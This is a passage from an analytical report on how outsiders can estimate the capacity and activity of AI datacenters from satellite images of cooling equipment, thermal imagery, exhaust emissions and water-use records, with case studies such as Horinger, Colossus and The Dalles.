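The largest published error came from misidentifying the equipment. Epoch AI applied its tower equation to Microsoft's Fairwater datacenter in Wisconsin and got 1.5 gigawatts, far too much for a building of that size. Epoch AI later learned that the machines were air-cooled condensers, which evaporate no water. A large fan moves much more heat when the air passing through it also picks up water vapour, so the tower equation overestimated how much heat each fan could remove.

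This answer was obviously too high, but if the same mistake had turned 60 megawatts into 120 at a smaller building, the result might have seemed reasonable.

Standard Amazon Web Services (AWS) buildings cause the opposite problem. The model can't produce an estimate for them because they have no obvious cooling fans outside, although Epoch AI notes that one can hold tens of thousands of Amazon's Trainium AI chips. An analyst who relied on visible cooling equipment could mistake such a building for a warehouse. Eliahou Ontiveros and colleagues describe an AWS campus in Manassas, Virginia, where the largest building has 50 megawatts of IT power and no apparent outdoor cooling units. They believe it draws in outside air through louvres and expels it through exhaust fans on the roof. Microsoft and Meta have used similar designs. One Microsoft design has a capacity of 48 megawatts and needs no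 cooling towers or dry coolers at a site near Phoenix, even in the Arizona climate.

Epoch AI expects this kind of cooling to become less practical as companies pack more power into each rack. For now, though, a building without outdoor fans may still contain AI chips.

The model also can't be used for sites that nobody has found. Epoch AI estimates that on 3 December 2026 its database covered 46 per cent of the world's deployed AI computing capacity, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 30 to 79 per cent. The database began with 13 American sites and about 15 per cent of the total, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), and had reached 86 sites and 44 per cent in September 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers* page. Much of the uncovered capacity may be in datacenters below 100 megawatts, which attract less news coverage and are harder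 to recognise from above.

### Capacity and load at Horinger

An estimate of capacity can be far from the power a site is using, as at Huawei's campus in Horinger, Inner Mongolia. In November 2026, Cottier and Bye applied the cooling model to high-resolution satellite images of the campus (*What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap*, 2026). They found four apparently complete buildings with dense cooling equipment and estimated that the equipment could support 286 megawatts of IT power.

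The researchers left out the campus's North zone, where the buildings had almost the same shape but far less cooling. One had three towers and a few small chillers on its roof, and another had no cooling equipment that they could make out. The researchers judged these buildings unlikely to contain powerful AI chips because AI servers need so much cooling. The equipment hadn't changed for at least six months, which makes it less likely that the images were taken halfway through installation.

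But six months may not be long enough to rule that out, because a building with little cooling today could still receive more. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* timeline describes a building in the South zone as structurally complete in February 2025 except for several cooling towers, and doesn't record their addition until March 2026.

Cottier and Bye judged that three of the four buildings with dense cooling were operating, partly because images showed moving fans and water vapour. The Epoch AI timeline lists a combined IT power of 170 megawatts for those three and a projected total of 216 once the fourth opens. The projected total is 70 megawatts less than the cooling equipment could support because the researchers multiply each building's capacity by 76 per cent, the reported share of server racks in use across the Horinger New Area, the wider district around the campus.

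This adjustment is sensible, but it rests on an average that may not describe Huawei's buildings. The three operating buildings would have about 224 megawatts of IT power, instead of 170, if their racks were all full, and about 112 if only half were in use. The cooling equipment would look the same in a photograph either way. The 170 megawatts is also the most that the installed servers are thought to draw, so their load will be lower whenever some are idle.

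Estimating computing capacity adds more uncertainty because the analyst must also work out which chips the building contains. Cottier and Bye inferred the mix at Horinger from Huawei's chip sales, allowing four months between sale and use. They estimated that the operating chips had the computing capacity of 81,000 Nvidia H100 processors, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 36,000 to 141,000.

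The amount of computing a datacenter can do with a given amount of power depends heavily on its chips. Epoch AI puts the IT power of the first and third Omaha buildings at 79 megawatts each. It estimates that the first, which opened in 2024, has the computing capacity of 40,000 H100s, and that the third, which it believes opened in mid-2026, has the capacity of about 111,000.

### Capacity as a ceiling

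A datacenter's cooling capacity limits its sustained load, because the servers overheat if they produce more heat than the cooling equipment can remove. If a building really has only 100 megawatts of cooling, an analyst can reject a claim that it steadily uses 300 megawatts. An estimate of the limit is less certain, because the model may be wrong by a factor of 1.4 or more, and it isn't an upper limit at all if some of the cooling equipment is out of sight. The limit also depends on the weather, since a chiller rated for a 35 °C day can usually remove more heat on a cold one.

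The cooling equipment's capacity gives only an upper limit on the load, because operators often install cooling before the servers arrive and size it for the hottest weather and the heaviest use they expect.

They also install spare units to keep servers running during a breakdown or repair. Suppose a building has twelve 2-megawatt chillers but needs only ten on its hottest day. An analyst who counts all twelve will estimate 24 megawatts of cooling when the building needs at most 20. The spares would raise the ceiling by 20 per cent even if the regression were perfect.

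Spare units usually look identical to the others, and they may be running too. A fan's power use rises with the cube of its speed, so slowing it by 10 per cent saves about 27 per cent of its electricity. Running twelve chillers with slow fans can therefore be cheaper than running ten with fast ones. An analyst who counted twelve chillers couldn't tell that two were spare without knowing the operator's plans.

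## Can outsiders tell a running datacenter from an idle one?

A site with 100 megawatts of cooling capacity may be using all of it or none. At an unpowered site, the servers are switched off or not yet installed. At an idle site, the servers are on but not running any jobs. At a partly loaded site, some of the servers are running jobs, and at a fully loaded one, nearly all of them are running at full capacity.

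### How much heat an idle site releases

AI servers use far less power when idle. In *Measurement of Generative AI Workload Power Profiles* (2026), Vercellino, Willard and colleagues measured servers with four Nvidia H100 processors and two ordinary processors (CPUs) each. An H100 drew 72.5 watts when idle and up to 696 watts in use, and an idle CPU drew 64.1 watts. The processors in one server therefore used about 420 watts when idle, or 12 per cent of their 3,520-watt maximum.

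That share is too low for a whole server, because it leaves out memory, fans and network equipment, which keep drawing power. *Benchmarking System Dynamics AI Assistants* (2026) roughly estimates, without measurement, that an idle H100 server draws 2 to 3 kilowatts. Vercellino and colleagues cite a test in which a larger H100 server peaked at 8.4 kilowatts. If the estimate applies to a server of that size, an idle server draws 24 to 36 per cent of its maximum power.

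For a site whose servers draw 100 megawatts at full load, these shares give:

| State | Heat from the servers |
|---|---|
| Unpowered | Close to zero |
| Idle | 12–36 MW |
| Half the servers busy, half idle | 56–68 MW |
| Fully loaded | 100 MW |

The cooling equipment also uses electricity, which adds to this heat. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (Ardestani, Piga and colleagues, 2026) describes a 150-megawatt Meta site with 83,000 Nvidia GB200 processors. Its planners allowed 0.3 megawatts for cooling and other mechanical equipment per 2.7 megawatts of IT power.

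Ordinary servers save much less power when idle than AI servers do. *Improving the Energy Efficiency of High Throughput Computing* (2026) measured two that used 54 and 66 per cent of their maximum power when idle. An idle 100-megawatt site full of these servers would release about as much heat as an AI site with half its servers busy. Even with a perfect heat measurement, someone who didn't know what was inside couldn't tell whether the site was running or idle.

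A datacenter at full load can also draw less power than it was designed for. The server that peaked at 8.4 kilowatts was rated at 10.2, so a site designed for 100 megawatts by adding up such ratings would peak at about 82. Meta's planners instead found that they could get the most computing from a fixed power budget by limiting each processor to 80 per cent of its maximum and installing more of them.

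Companies have a strong reason not to let AI servers sit idle. Ardestani and colleagues point out that buildings and processors cost far more than the electricity, so unused power means lost computing. A finished AI datacenter is therefore probably busy, and an analyst who always answered "running" would usually be right, as at Yongbyon. A sign is useful only if it looks different at the few sites that are idle.

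### What a photograph can rule out

Outsiders can most easily tell that a datacenter is not running when its building is unfinished. The Federation of American Scientists followed the construction of a 100-megawatt datacenter in Ajman, in the United Arab Emirates. In October 2024 the developer, Khazna, said the site would be operational by the third quarter of 2025. In April 2025 it said the steel structures were complete, but images from 3 April, 28 May and 10 June show foundation work still under way. The metal frame was only nearing completion in late August, and the roof was well advanced by 13 November.

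Khazna may have meant something else by "steel structures", and its April announcement had already moved completion of the first phase to December 2026. The August image still rules out the original date, because a building without a roof can't have been running AI servers.

The Federation's report concludes that photographs are better for tracking construction than ongoing activity, because little changes on the ground after a datacenter opens. Its second case, xAI's Colossus in Memphis, was already known to be operating, so the images show what a running site looks like but not whether an analyst could have recognised one without already knowing.

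At Colossus, the electrical equipment helped outsiders estimate the site's power capacity. One substation had a planned capacity of 150 megawatts, and the report estimates about the same for another of similar size. The local utility's statements broadly confirmed this. But a substation looks the same whatever power is passing through it, so photographs could not establish how much xAI was receiving. That figure came from the utility, which said in May 2025 that xAI was receiving 150 megawatts and had asked for 150 more.

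### Turning fans

Cooling fans are the best sign of activity in an ordinary satellite photograph, because a still image can show that they are turning. High-resolution satellites usually record each colour with a separate row of detectors, and the rows pass over the same spot a fraction of a second apart. Software then lines up everything that stayed still, but a spinning fan's blades are at a different angle in each colour. The combined picture therefore shows coloured wedges or smears where a stopped fan would look grey.

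Epoch AI uses these colours to judge whether buildings have opened. Its *Meta Eagle Mountain* listing says that coloured artifacts on many fans and cars parked at the entrances are together strong evidence that two buildings at the Utah site are operational. The cars add little to this evidence, since the Federation of American Scientists notes that vehicles show only that staff are probably present. Epoch AI's *CoreWeave Chester VA* listing relies only on coloured artifacts on the fans for one building in Virginia.

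The listings give 133 megawatts of IT power for Eagle Mountain and 82 for Chester, but the moving fans don't show that the servers were drawing that much. If every server at Chester were idle, the site would still have to remove roughly 10 to 30 megawatts of heat, which could keep many fans turning. Moving fans are good evidence that a site has power, but outsiders can't use them to tell whether it is idle or busy.

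Fan speed would help, but a colour image doesn't reveal it reliably. Suppose a satellite records two colours a tenth of a second apart, and a fan has six identical blades. At four turns a second, the blades move 2.4 times the spacing between them between the two recordings. This looks the same as a movement of 0.4 of a spacing, so the fan could instead be making only two-thirds of a turn a second. At exactly five turns a second, each blade would land where another had been, and the fan would seem to have stopped. A third colour recorded after a different interval could rule out some of these speeds. The image would also have to be sharp enough, and colour pixels are usually several times as wide as black-and-white ones, so the method works better on a tower fan 5 metres across than on a chiller fan of about 1 metre.

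Fans can also turn when no server is working. Wind can spin an unpowered fan, though probably not a whole row of them at similar speeds. Before servers arrive, engineers commonly test the cooling with load banks, which are electric heaters that stand in for the servers. Such a test releases heat, so it would also mislead an analyst with a thermal camera, much as a hot functional test can at a new reactor. The test usually ends within days or weeks, so repeated images would help distinguish it from normal operation.

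An observer could also mistake a running datacenter for an idle one. In cold weather, a cooling tower can release heat with its fans off, and some datacenters have no fans visible from above.

### The same load in different weather

Even an accurate count of moving fans would be a poor measure of load, because the airflow a cooler needs depends on the weather. If a dry cooler receives water at 45 °C, the water is 10 °C warmer than the air on a 35 °C day and 40 °C warmer on a 5 °C day. Each cubic metre of the colder air can carry away about four times as much heat, so the same load needs about a quarter of the airflow. An analyst comparing images from January and July might therefore mistake warmer weather for growth at the site.

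Meta's measurements show this seasonal effect. Ardestani and colleagues plotted the daily peak power used by cooling and other mechanical equipment at one switchboard in the first ten months of 2025. This peak rose in summer and at times exceeded the planners' estimate.

Fan control also weakens the link between temperature and load. At full load, a cooler's exhaust might be 10 °C warmer than the outside air. If the load falls to a quarter and the fans keep their speed, the difference will drop to 2.5 °C. But if the controls slow the fans to a quarter of their speed, the difference will stay at about 10 °C. The metal around the fans could then look much the same in a thermal image at 25 megawatts as at 100.

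Some operators switch off whole units instead, so the number of warm units would follow the load more closely. An outsider can't tell which of these rules applies without knowing how the operator controls the cooling.

### Drones and street-level measurements

A camera near the site can remove some of these doubts. Epoch AI sometimes uses drone video and thermal images to find out when a datacenter has started operating. From about 100 metres up, each pixel of a thermal image can cover less than a hand's length, which is enough detail to show individual chiller fans. A drone can also fly before dawn, when the sun isn't heating the equipment, and stay long enough to record units switching on and off.

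An analyst can measure fan speed from video if the camera is fast enough. When a six-bladed fan turns five times a second, 30 blades pass a given point each second. The fan would look nearly motionless in ordinary video of 30 frames a second, but a camera recording 240 frames a second would easily capture its rotation. From the fan's speed and design, the analyst could estimate the airflow, then use the rise in air temperature to calculate the heat. Air-cooled equipment has no evaporation to complicate the calculation, but the temperature rise remains uncertain because thermal cameras barely detect air.

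For *Turning down the heat from data centers* (2026), Arizona State University researchers in Phoenix drove cars with fast-response thermometers around four datacenter sites of 36 to 169 megawatts between June and October 2025. Air left the cooling equipment 8 to 14 °C warmer than the surrounding air. Downwind air was on average 0.7 to 0.9 °C warmer than upwind air and at most about 2 °C warmer, and the researchers could detect the difference up to about 500 metres from the perimeter.

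Measuring upwind and downwind at the same time removes most of the effect of the weather, but not the heat that the site's sunlit roofs and car parks add to the air. Measurements around a finished but unopened datacenter would show how large this effect is, and measuring at night would reduce it. The method could provide evidence of activity at a site with public roads around it. Both it and a drone would be much harder to use at a guarded site in another country.

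### The Rockdale image

A satellite can image such a site without anyone's permission. In December 2025, SatVu released a thermal image of a computing site to show what its satellites could do. SatVu (2025) identifies the site only as the flagship datacenter of a bitcoin mining company in Rockdale, Texas. *Satellites reveal heat leaking from largest US cryptocurrency mining center* notes that Riot Platforms has a mine in the town that uses 700 megawatts.

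Bitcoin mining uses specialised chips that repeat one kind of calculation, so the heat in the image comes from computing that isn't AI. A mine is also an easier subject than an AI datacenter because mining machines normally run at full power or not at all, while an AI server's power use changes with its workload.

SatVu says the image shows "near-real-time activity". But Payload's *SatVu Plans to Target Data Center Market with HotSat-2* reports that HotSat-1 took the image before its camera failed, so it dates from 2023 and was about two years old when released.

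The image shows differences in warmth among cooling units, transformers and electrical yards, which is good evidence that some of the equipment was releasing heat. SatVu goes further, saying the image makes clear which parts of the site were active and which were dormant. That is plausible where a whole building and its equipment are cold, but less certain for single units, because a cold cooler may be a spare for a fully loaded building. A warm transformer isn't conclusive either, since a transformer connected to the grid gives off some heat even when nothing is drawing power through it.

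SatVu also says that such heat patterns show whether new phases are starting up as expected and how energy use shifts over time. A series of images might show this, but a single image can't show change.

The release gives no temperatures, no capture time and no figure for the mine's power use at that moment, so readers can't use it to check the image against measured load. Bitcoin mines in Texas often shut down for a few hours when electricity is expensive, so an analyst could compare an image from one of those hours with one from an ordinary night to see how different the site looks with its machines off. If the operator also disclosed its power use on several nights, the analyst could check whether the heat in the images rises with load.

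Thomas Cobti, SatVu's vice-president for business development, made a more modest claim to Payload: the images can show when a datacenter turns on its air conditioning, when substations begin to emit heat and when water-cooling systems are in use. A first start is the easiest case to detect, because an analyst can compare the same equipment before and after. Investors would pay to learn about an opening before the company announces it, so SatVu has a commercial reason to promote this use.

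HotSat-2 has been able to take such images since spring 2026, but the examples SatVu has published come from other industries. The satellite's first released images showed two refineries and a gas plant. The picture with the SatNews report on HotSat-3's first images shows Ras Laffan, a gas-processing centre in Qatar.

### Warm roofs and hot generators

The Federation of American Scientists suggests that researchers use thermal images to look for heat from datacenters' walls, roofs, chillers and substations. Roofs are the least promising, because sunshine can easily warm them more than the little heat that leaks through modern insulation.

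*Thermal amplification by large-footprint buildings in cold-climate cities* found that very large buildings were 3 to 6 °C warmer than the surrounding city in summer Landsat images. A datacenter roof 5 °C warmer than its neighbourhood would therefore not be unusual for a building of that size. The study gives typical errors of 1 to 3 °C for Landsat surface temperatures.

An empty building can look warmer than one in use. *Determining the Impact of Urban Vacant and Abandoned Land* recorded average surface temperatures in Houston of 72 °C for abandoned buildings and 50 °C for buildings in use. The absolute figures are doubtful because the same survey put patches of trees at 12 °C, implausibly far below buildings so close by. But neglected roofs are often darker and absorb more sunlight, so it is believable that the abandoned buildings were warmer.

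Generators are much hotter than roofs, and they can release more heat than the computers they supply. A gas turbine that is 40 per cent efficient gives off 150 megawatts of heat for every 100 megawatts of electricity it generates. The servers turn that electricity into heat too, so an analyst who attributed all the site's heat to them would overestimate their power by a factor of 2.5.

At Colossus, xAI had permission in 2024 for 15 temporary turbines, but aerial photographs showed 35 by April 2025. A satellite image from 19 October showed 12. These counts were useful for checking permits, but a photograph doesn't show whether a turbine is burning fuel. A sharp thermal image probably would, because turbine exhaust is hundreds of degrees hotter than the air from a chiller. If the turbines supply only the datacenter, running turbines are good evidence that it is drawing power. Running diesel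 backup generators are weaker evidence, because operators test them regularly.

Exhaust gases are a sign of activity that doesn't depend on temperature. *Quantifying AI data center nitrogen oxide (NOx) emissions from space* (2026) used NASA's TEMPO instrument to detect nitrogen oxides from a gas plant in Southaven, Mississippi. The plant supplies Colossus 2, a newer datacenter roughly 1.5 kilometres away in Memphis. The study puts the datacenter at about 770,000 AI processors and nearly 1 gigawatt of power demand in July 2026.

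TEMPO measures the contiguous United States every hour in daylight, far more often than a HotSat satellite can image one site. Its pixels cover about 2 by 4.5 kilometres, so they also include traffic and other industry, and only a large source will stand out. Emissions rise with fuel use, but they also depend on the turbines and their pollution controls. The datacenter may also take some of its power from the grid. Analysts can therefore use this method to judge that a site is drawing a lot of power, but to convert the emissions into a load they would need information about the plant and the site's other power supplies.

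### Does the land around a datacenter get warmer?

If waste heat warmed the ground for kilometres around a datacenter, even coarse satellite images could reveal when it opened. Marinoni, Lio’ and colleagues (2026) report such warming in *The data heat island effect*. They used land-surface temperatures from NASA's MODIS sensors for 2004 to 2024, on a 500-metre grid, and selected 8,472 datacenters outside dense urban areas. After removing seasonal variation, they compared the temperature at each site when it began operating with the average over the preceding months or years. They found an average rise of about 2 °C, and a rise of 1 °C as far as 4.5 kilometres away.

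The comparison had no control group of warehouses or other new buildings, so it doesn't separate waste heat from the effects of construction. The writer Andy Masley calculates that roofs and paving could easily produce the result. If built surfaces are 20 °C warmer than grass in sunshine, covering a tenth of a 500-metre pixel (25,000 square metres) with them would raise the pixel's average temperature by 2 °C.

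Masley also checks whether a datacenter gives off enough waste heat to keep the ground around it 1.5 °C warmer. Spread over a circle with a radius of 1.6 kilometres, the heat from a 100-megawatt datacenter comes to about 12.5 watts per square metre. That much warming takes at least 15 watts per square metre, so the heat would not be enough even if all of it reached the ground. Most of it rises and blows away. Masley assumes that 2 to 5 per cent reaches the ground, which would warm the ground by 0.02 to 0.05 °C. The percentage is a guess, but the conclusion would hold even if the guess were far off. *Data centers face new scrutiny over heat island effect* (Judge, 2026) adds that most of the sites in the study were only about 10 to 20 megawatts.

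Construction doesn't completely explain the result either. The reported temperature jumps when a datacenter starts operating, although builders clear and pave the land months earlier. If construction had caused the rise, the months just before opening should already have been warm, and the jump should look smaller against the previous year than against the previous ten. Marinoni and colleagues report almost the same average for both, 2.03 °C and 2.12 °C. Waste heat doesn't explain a sudden jump any better, since operators usually fill a datacenter with servers gradually.

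The spread of the results is also odd. Every site warmed by at least 0.3 °C, although ordinary weather variation should have left some of the several thousand sites cooler than their earlier average. Masley suspects that the opening dates are unreliable, but wrong dates would make the jump look more gradual. An error in how the researchers processed or aligned the data seems at least as likely. Until someone explains the jump, the study is poor evidence that outsiders can detect a datacenter's operation from the temperature of the land around it.

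A smaller study in Uruguay did try to separate the two effects. In an investigation published by the Pulitzer Center, the journalism group Amenaza Roboto examined Landsat temperatures around a datacenter in Pando owned by Antel, the state telecommunications company. The datacenter has a maximum capacity of 12 megawatts, and one of its four server rooms was empty when the journalists visited. They compared temperatures from 2000–2013, before construction, with those from 2017–2025, when the datacenter was operating, and used a nearby post office depot and a textile warehouse as controls. Their model also accounted for vegetation, built surfaces and distance from the building.

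The site warmed by 2.1 °C relative to its surroundings. In the model, about 0.2 °C of this comes from a background trend, 1.6 °C from changes in the land and 0.32 °C from the datacenter's operation. Temperatures stayed nearly level for the first 150 metres around the datacenter but fell with distance around the two warehouses.

The operating effect of 0.32 °C is physically plausible. Keeping all the ground within 150 metres that much warmer would take about 0.3 megawatts at Masley's rate of heat loss. That is around 3 per cent of the 9 megawatts that three full server rooms might release, which is within Masley's range for the share of heat that reaches the ground.

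The statistical evidence is weaker than the journalists suggest. They put the probability of a chance result at less than one in a billion, based on 32,861 temperature readings. But neighbouring readings from the same image are not independent, and all the readings come from one datacenter and two control buildings. If the datacenter's roof or equipment yard absorbs more sunlight than the control buildings, and the model's variables don't capture this, the model's estimate of waste heat would include the difference. Data from several datacenters, including some that stood finished but empty, would be a better test.

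Even if the 0.32 °C figure is correct, it is an average over nine years of images. A single Landsat reading can be off by several times that amount, so the method might confirm that a datacenter had operated for years but couldn't show whether the servers were running on a particular day.

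## What do water withdrawals and discharges reveal?

A thermal image records a site's warmth at one moment, but a water meter measures its water use all year. If a datacenter uses evaporative cooling towers, most of its heat leaves in water vapour, and the operator has to replace the lost water, usually from a public supply. An outsider with the utility's records can then estimate the site's average load, but the estimate can be badly wrong if some of the heat leaves in other ways.

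### From heat to litres

*Small Bottle, Big Pipe* (Han, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes withdrawal, which is all the water a site takes in, from consumption, which is the part it doesn't return. At a cooling tower, consumption is almost entirely evaporation. Most of the rest of the water withdrawn is blowdown, which operators drain from the tower so that minerals left behind by evaporation don't build up and form scale.

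Evaporating a kilogram of water at typical cooling tower temperatures takes about 2.43 megajoules. A kilowatt-hour is 3.6 megajoules, so removing a kilowatt-hour of heat entirely by evaporation uses 3.6 / 2.43 ≈ 1.48 kilograms of water, or about 1.5 litres. At that rate, a tower that removes 100 megawatts of heat around the clock, or 2.4 million kilowatt-hours a day, evaporates about 3.6 million litres daily.

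The amount of blowdown depends on how far the operator lets the minerals concentrate. If the tower's water is C times as rich in minerals as the incoming water, each litre of blowdown carries away the minerals that arrived in C litres. Withdrawal W, evaporation E and blowdown B then satisfy two balances, one for water and one for minerals:

W = E + B and W = C × B, so W = E × C / (C − 1)

If the minerals concentrate fourfold, the 100-megawatt tower withdraws about 4.7 million litres (1.25 million US gallons) of water a day and drains about 1.2 million litres. The other three-quarters evaporates, which is about the average share that Han and colleagues found for American datacenters.

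Company figures are close to this calculation. Han and colleagues cite a large operator whose evaporatively cooled sites consumed 1.55 litres per kilowatt-hour of IT energy in 2024. The match is partly luck, because the towers also removed heat from chillers and power supplies, which raises the figure, while some heat left by warming the air, which lowers it.

### Estimating load at The Dalles

Google's datacenters in The Dalles, Oregon, are a good place to try the calculation in reverse, because the city has to release its records of their water use. Rogoway (2022), in *Google's Water Use Soaring in the Dalles, Records Show*, reports that the city gave up a 13-month legal fight with The Oregonian newspaper, handed over ten years of figures and agreed to honour later requests.

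The records put the city's supply to Google in 2021 at 355 million gallons. Google separately stated that it consumed almost 275 million gallons there that year. About 77 per cent of the water therefore evaporated, which corresponds to minerals concentrating a little more than fourfold. The average load follows from

Load = consumption / (1.48 × f × hours)

where load is in kilowatts, consumption is in litres, and f is the share of the heat that leaves by evaporation. For 2021, 275 million gallons is 1,041 million litres. If all the heat left by evaporation, that gives 703 million kilowatt-hours over the year, or an average of 80 megawatts.

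The table uses the same 77 per cent for later years. The 2024 figure comes from *The Dalles’ mayor called OPB’s data center story inaccurate* (Ehrlich, 2026), and the 2025 figure comes from Latitude Media.

| Year | Water supplied to Google (million gallons) | Average load if f = 1 | Average load if f = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 355 | 80 MW | 100 MW |
| 2024 | 434 | 98 MW | 123 MW |
| 2025 | About 550 | 124 MW | 155 MW |

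These estimates cover the heat passing through the towers, so they include heat from any electricity that chillers use. That should be a small correction here, since Google reports a cooling overhead of only 6 per cent at its second campus in the city. *As Google's water demands grow, The Dalles aims to pull more* (Ehrlich, 2026) reports that Google completed one new building in 2025 and planned another for 2026, which is consistent with the increase in 2025. A hot summer could also explain part of that increase.

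Google hasn't published a figure for its actual power use in the city, so the estimates can't be checked directly. BPA's *Quenett Creek Substation*, a project note from the federal agency that runs much of the region's grid, gives an expected load of 300 megawatts for a datacenter expansion served by the local utility. The note doesn't name the customer, and planned power is often well above actual use, so it shows only that loads of about this size are plausible.

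### Weather and seasonal cooling

The share of heat that leaves by evaporation depends on the air entering the tower. If the air enters at 0 °C and 80 per cent humidity and leaves saturated at 20 °C, evaporation removes only about 60 per cent of the heat, and the rest warms the air. If desert air enters at 42 °C and 10 per cent humidity and leaves saturated at 32 °C, evaporation removes all the servers' heat and also cools the air. The tower therefore uses about 20 per cent more than the 1.48 litres per kilowatt-hour needed to remove the servers' heat alone. The same load needs about twice as much water in the desert heat as in the cold.

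Measurements show that estimating a datacenter's computing load from its water use can be misleading. Han and colleagues describe a tower-cooled datacenter in Phoenix, Arizona, whose load was nearly constant throughout 2019. Its water use per kilowatt-hour was 46 per cent above average in the peak month, so an analyst who ignored the weather would have inferred a large rise in load. They also report that some Arizona datacenters used more than 9 litres per kilowatt-hour in their peak months. That is six times the amount needed to remove the servers' heat by evaporation, and far more than dry air could explain. At such a site, an estimate based on water use would be about six times the actual load.

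The problem is worse where the operator uses water only in hot weather. Microsoft's datacenters in West Des Moines, Iowa, use outside air for cooling most of the year and withdraw water only when the temperature exceeds 29.3 °C, according to Fortune (2023). They withdrew about 11.5 million gallons in July 2022 and, according to Techstrong IT, 2.1 million in May 2025. If three-quarters of the water evaporated and carried away all the heat, the average loads would be about 30 megawatts in July and 5 in May. But most of the difference probably comes from the weather, because May in Iowa has few hours above 29.3 °C.

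Han and colleagues cite a reported figure of 0.19 litres per kilowatt-hour for a technology company's Iowa campus in 2022, about an eighth of what full evaporative cooling would need. Even with a full year of water bills, an analyst who assumed full evaporative cooling would therefore estimate only about an eighth of the campus's real load.

Microsoft's Iowa site housed the supercomputer that trained GPT-4, and OpenAI says the training finished in August 2022. The training may well have raised the site's load in July 2022, but July is also usually Iowa's hottest month. One month's water total can't separate the effect of extra computing from that of extra hours above the temperature at which the cooling system starts using water.

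### What the records include and leave out

A utility's records may cover more or less than the water that cools the servers. West Des Moines has five Microsoft sites, each with several buildings, so a citywide total can't show which site or building was busy. The sites' bills also include water for toilets and kitchens, which makes up the largest share in cool months, when the cooling system uses little.

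The Hillsboro Water Department (2026) in Oregon estimates that the city's datacenters used about 111 million gallons in 2025, or 1.76 per cent of the city's demand. The estimate is inexact because the department has no separate customer class for datacenters. It identified about 14 sites from lists of addresses, and it has no figures for the part of the city that another utility supplies. Under the same assumptions as for West Des Moines, the estimated water use would imply less than 2 megawatts per site. It is more likely that the datacenters use low-water cooling than that they are nearly empty.

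Construction can also raise water use. In August 2023, a corporate campus in West Des Moines used about 15 million gallons, more than ten times its monthly average. Han and colleagues think building work was the likely cause. A similar jump at a datacenter could be mistaken for the start of operations.

Other records, such as drinking-water bills, can omit some of the water a datacenter withdraws. Google's *2023 Environmental Report* puts reclaimed wastewater and other non-potable supplies at 23 per cent of its datacenters' withdrawals, excluding seawater. Storage can also obscure when a datacenter uses water. Google has given The Dalles a system that stores water in the rainy season for use in drier months, so the city may draw water from its source months before a datacenter uses it. Readings from the datacenter's own meter avoid that problem, unless the site has a large tank.

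Some published totals for datacenter water use include the water that power stations use to generate the datacenters' electricity. Latitude Media cites estimates that American datacenters used 17 billion gallons directly in 2023 and 200 billion indirectly. Treating the combined total as the datacenters' own cooling water would overestimate their cooling load by a factor of about 13.

Planning documents can mislead in much the same way, because they usually give the most water a site may take. In Botetourt County, Virginia, officials agreed to supply a planned Google campus with up to 2 million gallons a day, possibly rising to 8 million. Google's head of infrastructure, Ben Townsend, told Latitude Media that such figures allow for events like a fire or the hottest day of the year and don't indicate annual use. Google has an interest in making its water use look small, but other evidence supports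 Townsend here. Han and colleagues found that datacenters' peak daily use is typically 3 to 10 times their average.

### How often companies and utilities report

Google publishes annual water use for individual datacenter locations. Latitude Media describes it as the only major technology company to do so, although Han and colleagues found site-level withdrawal figures from two of the five large companies they studied. The Dalles also agreed to disclose annual totals. West Des Moines Water Works' financial reports are more useful to an analyst because they give monthly use by the utility's largest customers.

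Companywide totals are newer but reveal much less. Google's *2026 Environmental Report* (2026) says the company replenished about 7.7 billion gallons of water in 2025, roughly 78 per cent of its freshwater consumption, which implies that it consumed about 9.9 billion gallons. Axios' *Google's AI boom sends emissions, power use soaring* (2026) reports that water use reached a record. Google used 43.6 billion kilowatt-hours of electricity in the same year, according to New Project Media's *Google’s global electricity consumption grew to 43.6 TWh last year* (2026). Dividing water consumption by electricity use gives about 0.86 litres per kilowatt-hour, but this average includes offices and sites with very different cooling.

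Neither annual nor monthly totals could reliably show a change of load within a month. If a 100-megawatt site ran at half load for three days, its water use would fall by 5 per cent for a 30-day month and by 0.4 per cent for the year. A few cool days could have the same effect. The most recent figure for West Des Moines is a single nine-month total. Business Record's *Energy, water use under close watch as data centers expand in Iowa* reports that Microsoft used 48.75 million gallons there from January to September 2025.

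Hourly meter readings would be much better. At a site that relied entirely on cooling towers, halving the load would roughly halve evaporation within hours, and an analyst could correct for temperature and humidity. But operators have reasons to keep such readings private. Google once argued that even its annual water use in The Dalles was a trade secret, and Townsend later told Ehrlich that the company had been protecting the physical security of its sites. A government hiding a datacenter would be even less likely to release hourly readings.

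### Full load with little water

The liquid that cools AI servers usually circulates in a sealed loop, so it doesn't evaporate and operators rarely need to add more. If air-cooled chillers or dry coolers release the heat outdoors, no water evaporates there either. Such a site uses almost as little water at full load as when idle, so low water use is not evidence that the servers are off.

The large AI datacenter that Microsoft plans in Wisconsin would need an average of only about 23,000 gallons of water a day, according to Han and colleagues, with a peak of 700,000 gallons to cool its non-AI servers in hot weather. Estimating the site's load from the average, assuming three-quarters of the water evaporates, would give only 1.8 megawatts, enough for about 15 racks of current AI processors.

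The same error appears across whole regions. Loudoun County, Virginia, has one of the world's largest concentrations of datacenters. The datacenters served by its main water utility withdrew 10.9 million gallons on their peak day in 2024, which would imply about 870 megawatts if they relied entirely on evaporative cooling. Han and colleagues put their IT load at about 4,000 megawatts. The water-based figure is lower because many of the sites use dry cooling.

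When a company calls its cooling "closed-loop," it may mean only the liquid inside the building, so the site may still evaporate water outdoors. Meta describes its datacenter in Lebanon, Indiana, as a closed-loop system that recirculates the same water, but the company has secured 8 million gallons a day from the city. Han and colleagues explain that the datacenter will use evaporation outdoors in the hottest weather. An analyst therefore has to identify the outdoor equipment before using a water bill to estimate load.

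Dry cooling usually takes more electricity, especially in summer, but operators may have little choice where water is scarce. Google says it uses air cooling or recycled water where the local water source is at high risk. West Des Moines Water Works announced in 2022 that it would consider new datacenters only if they greatly reduced peak water use, and Microsoft is now planning buildings there that need no water for cooling. The campus's load could therefore grow without a matching rise in water use.

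Differences between companies are just as large. In 2024, average water consumption at the five large technology companies that Han and colleagues studied ranged from 0.10 to 1.36 litres per kilowatt-hour of IT energy. The same volume of water could therefore correspond to nearly 14 times as much load at one company as at another.

### Blowdown and reactor discharge

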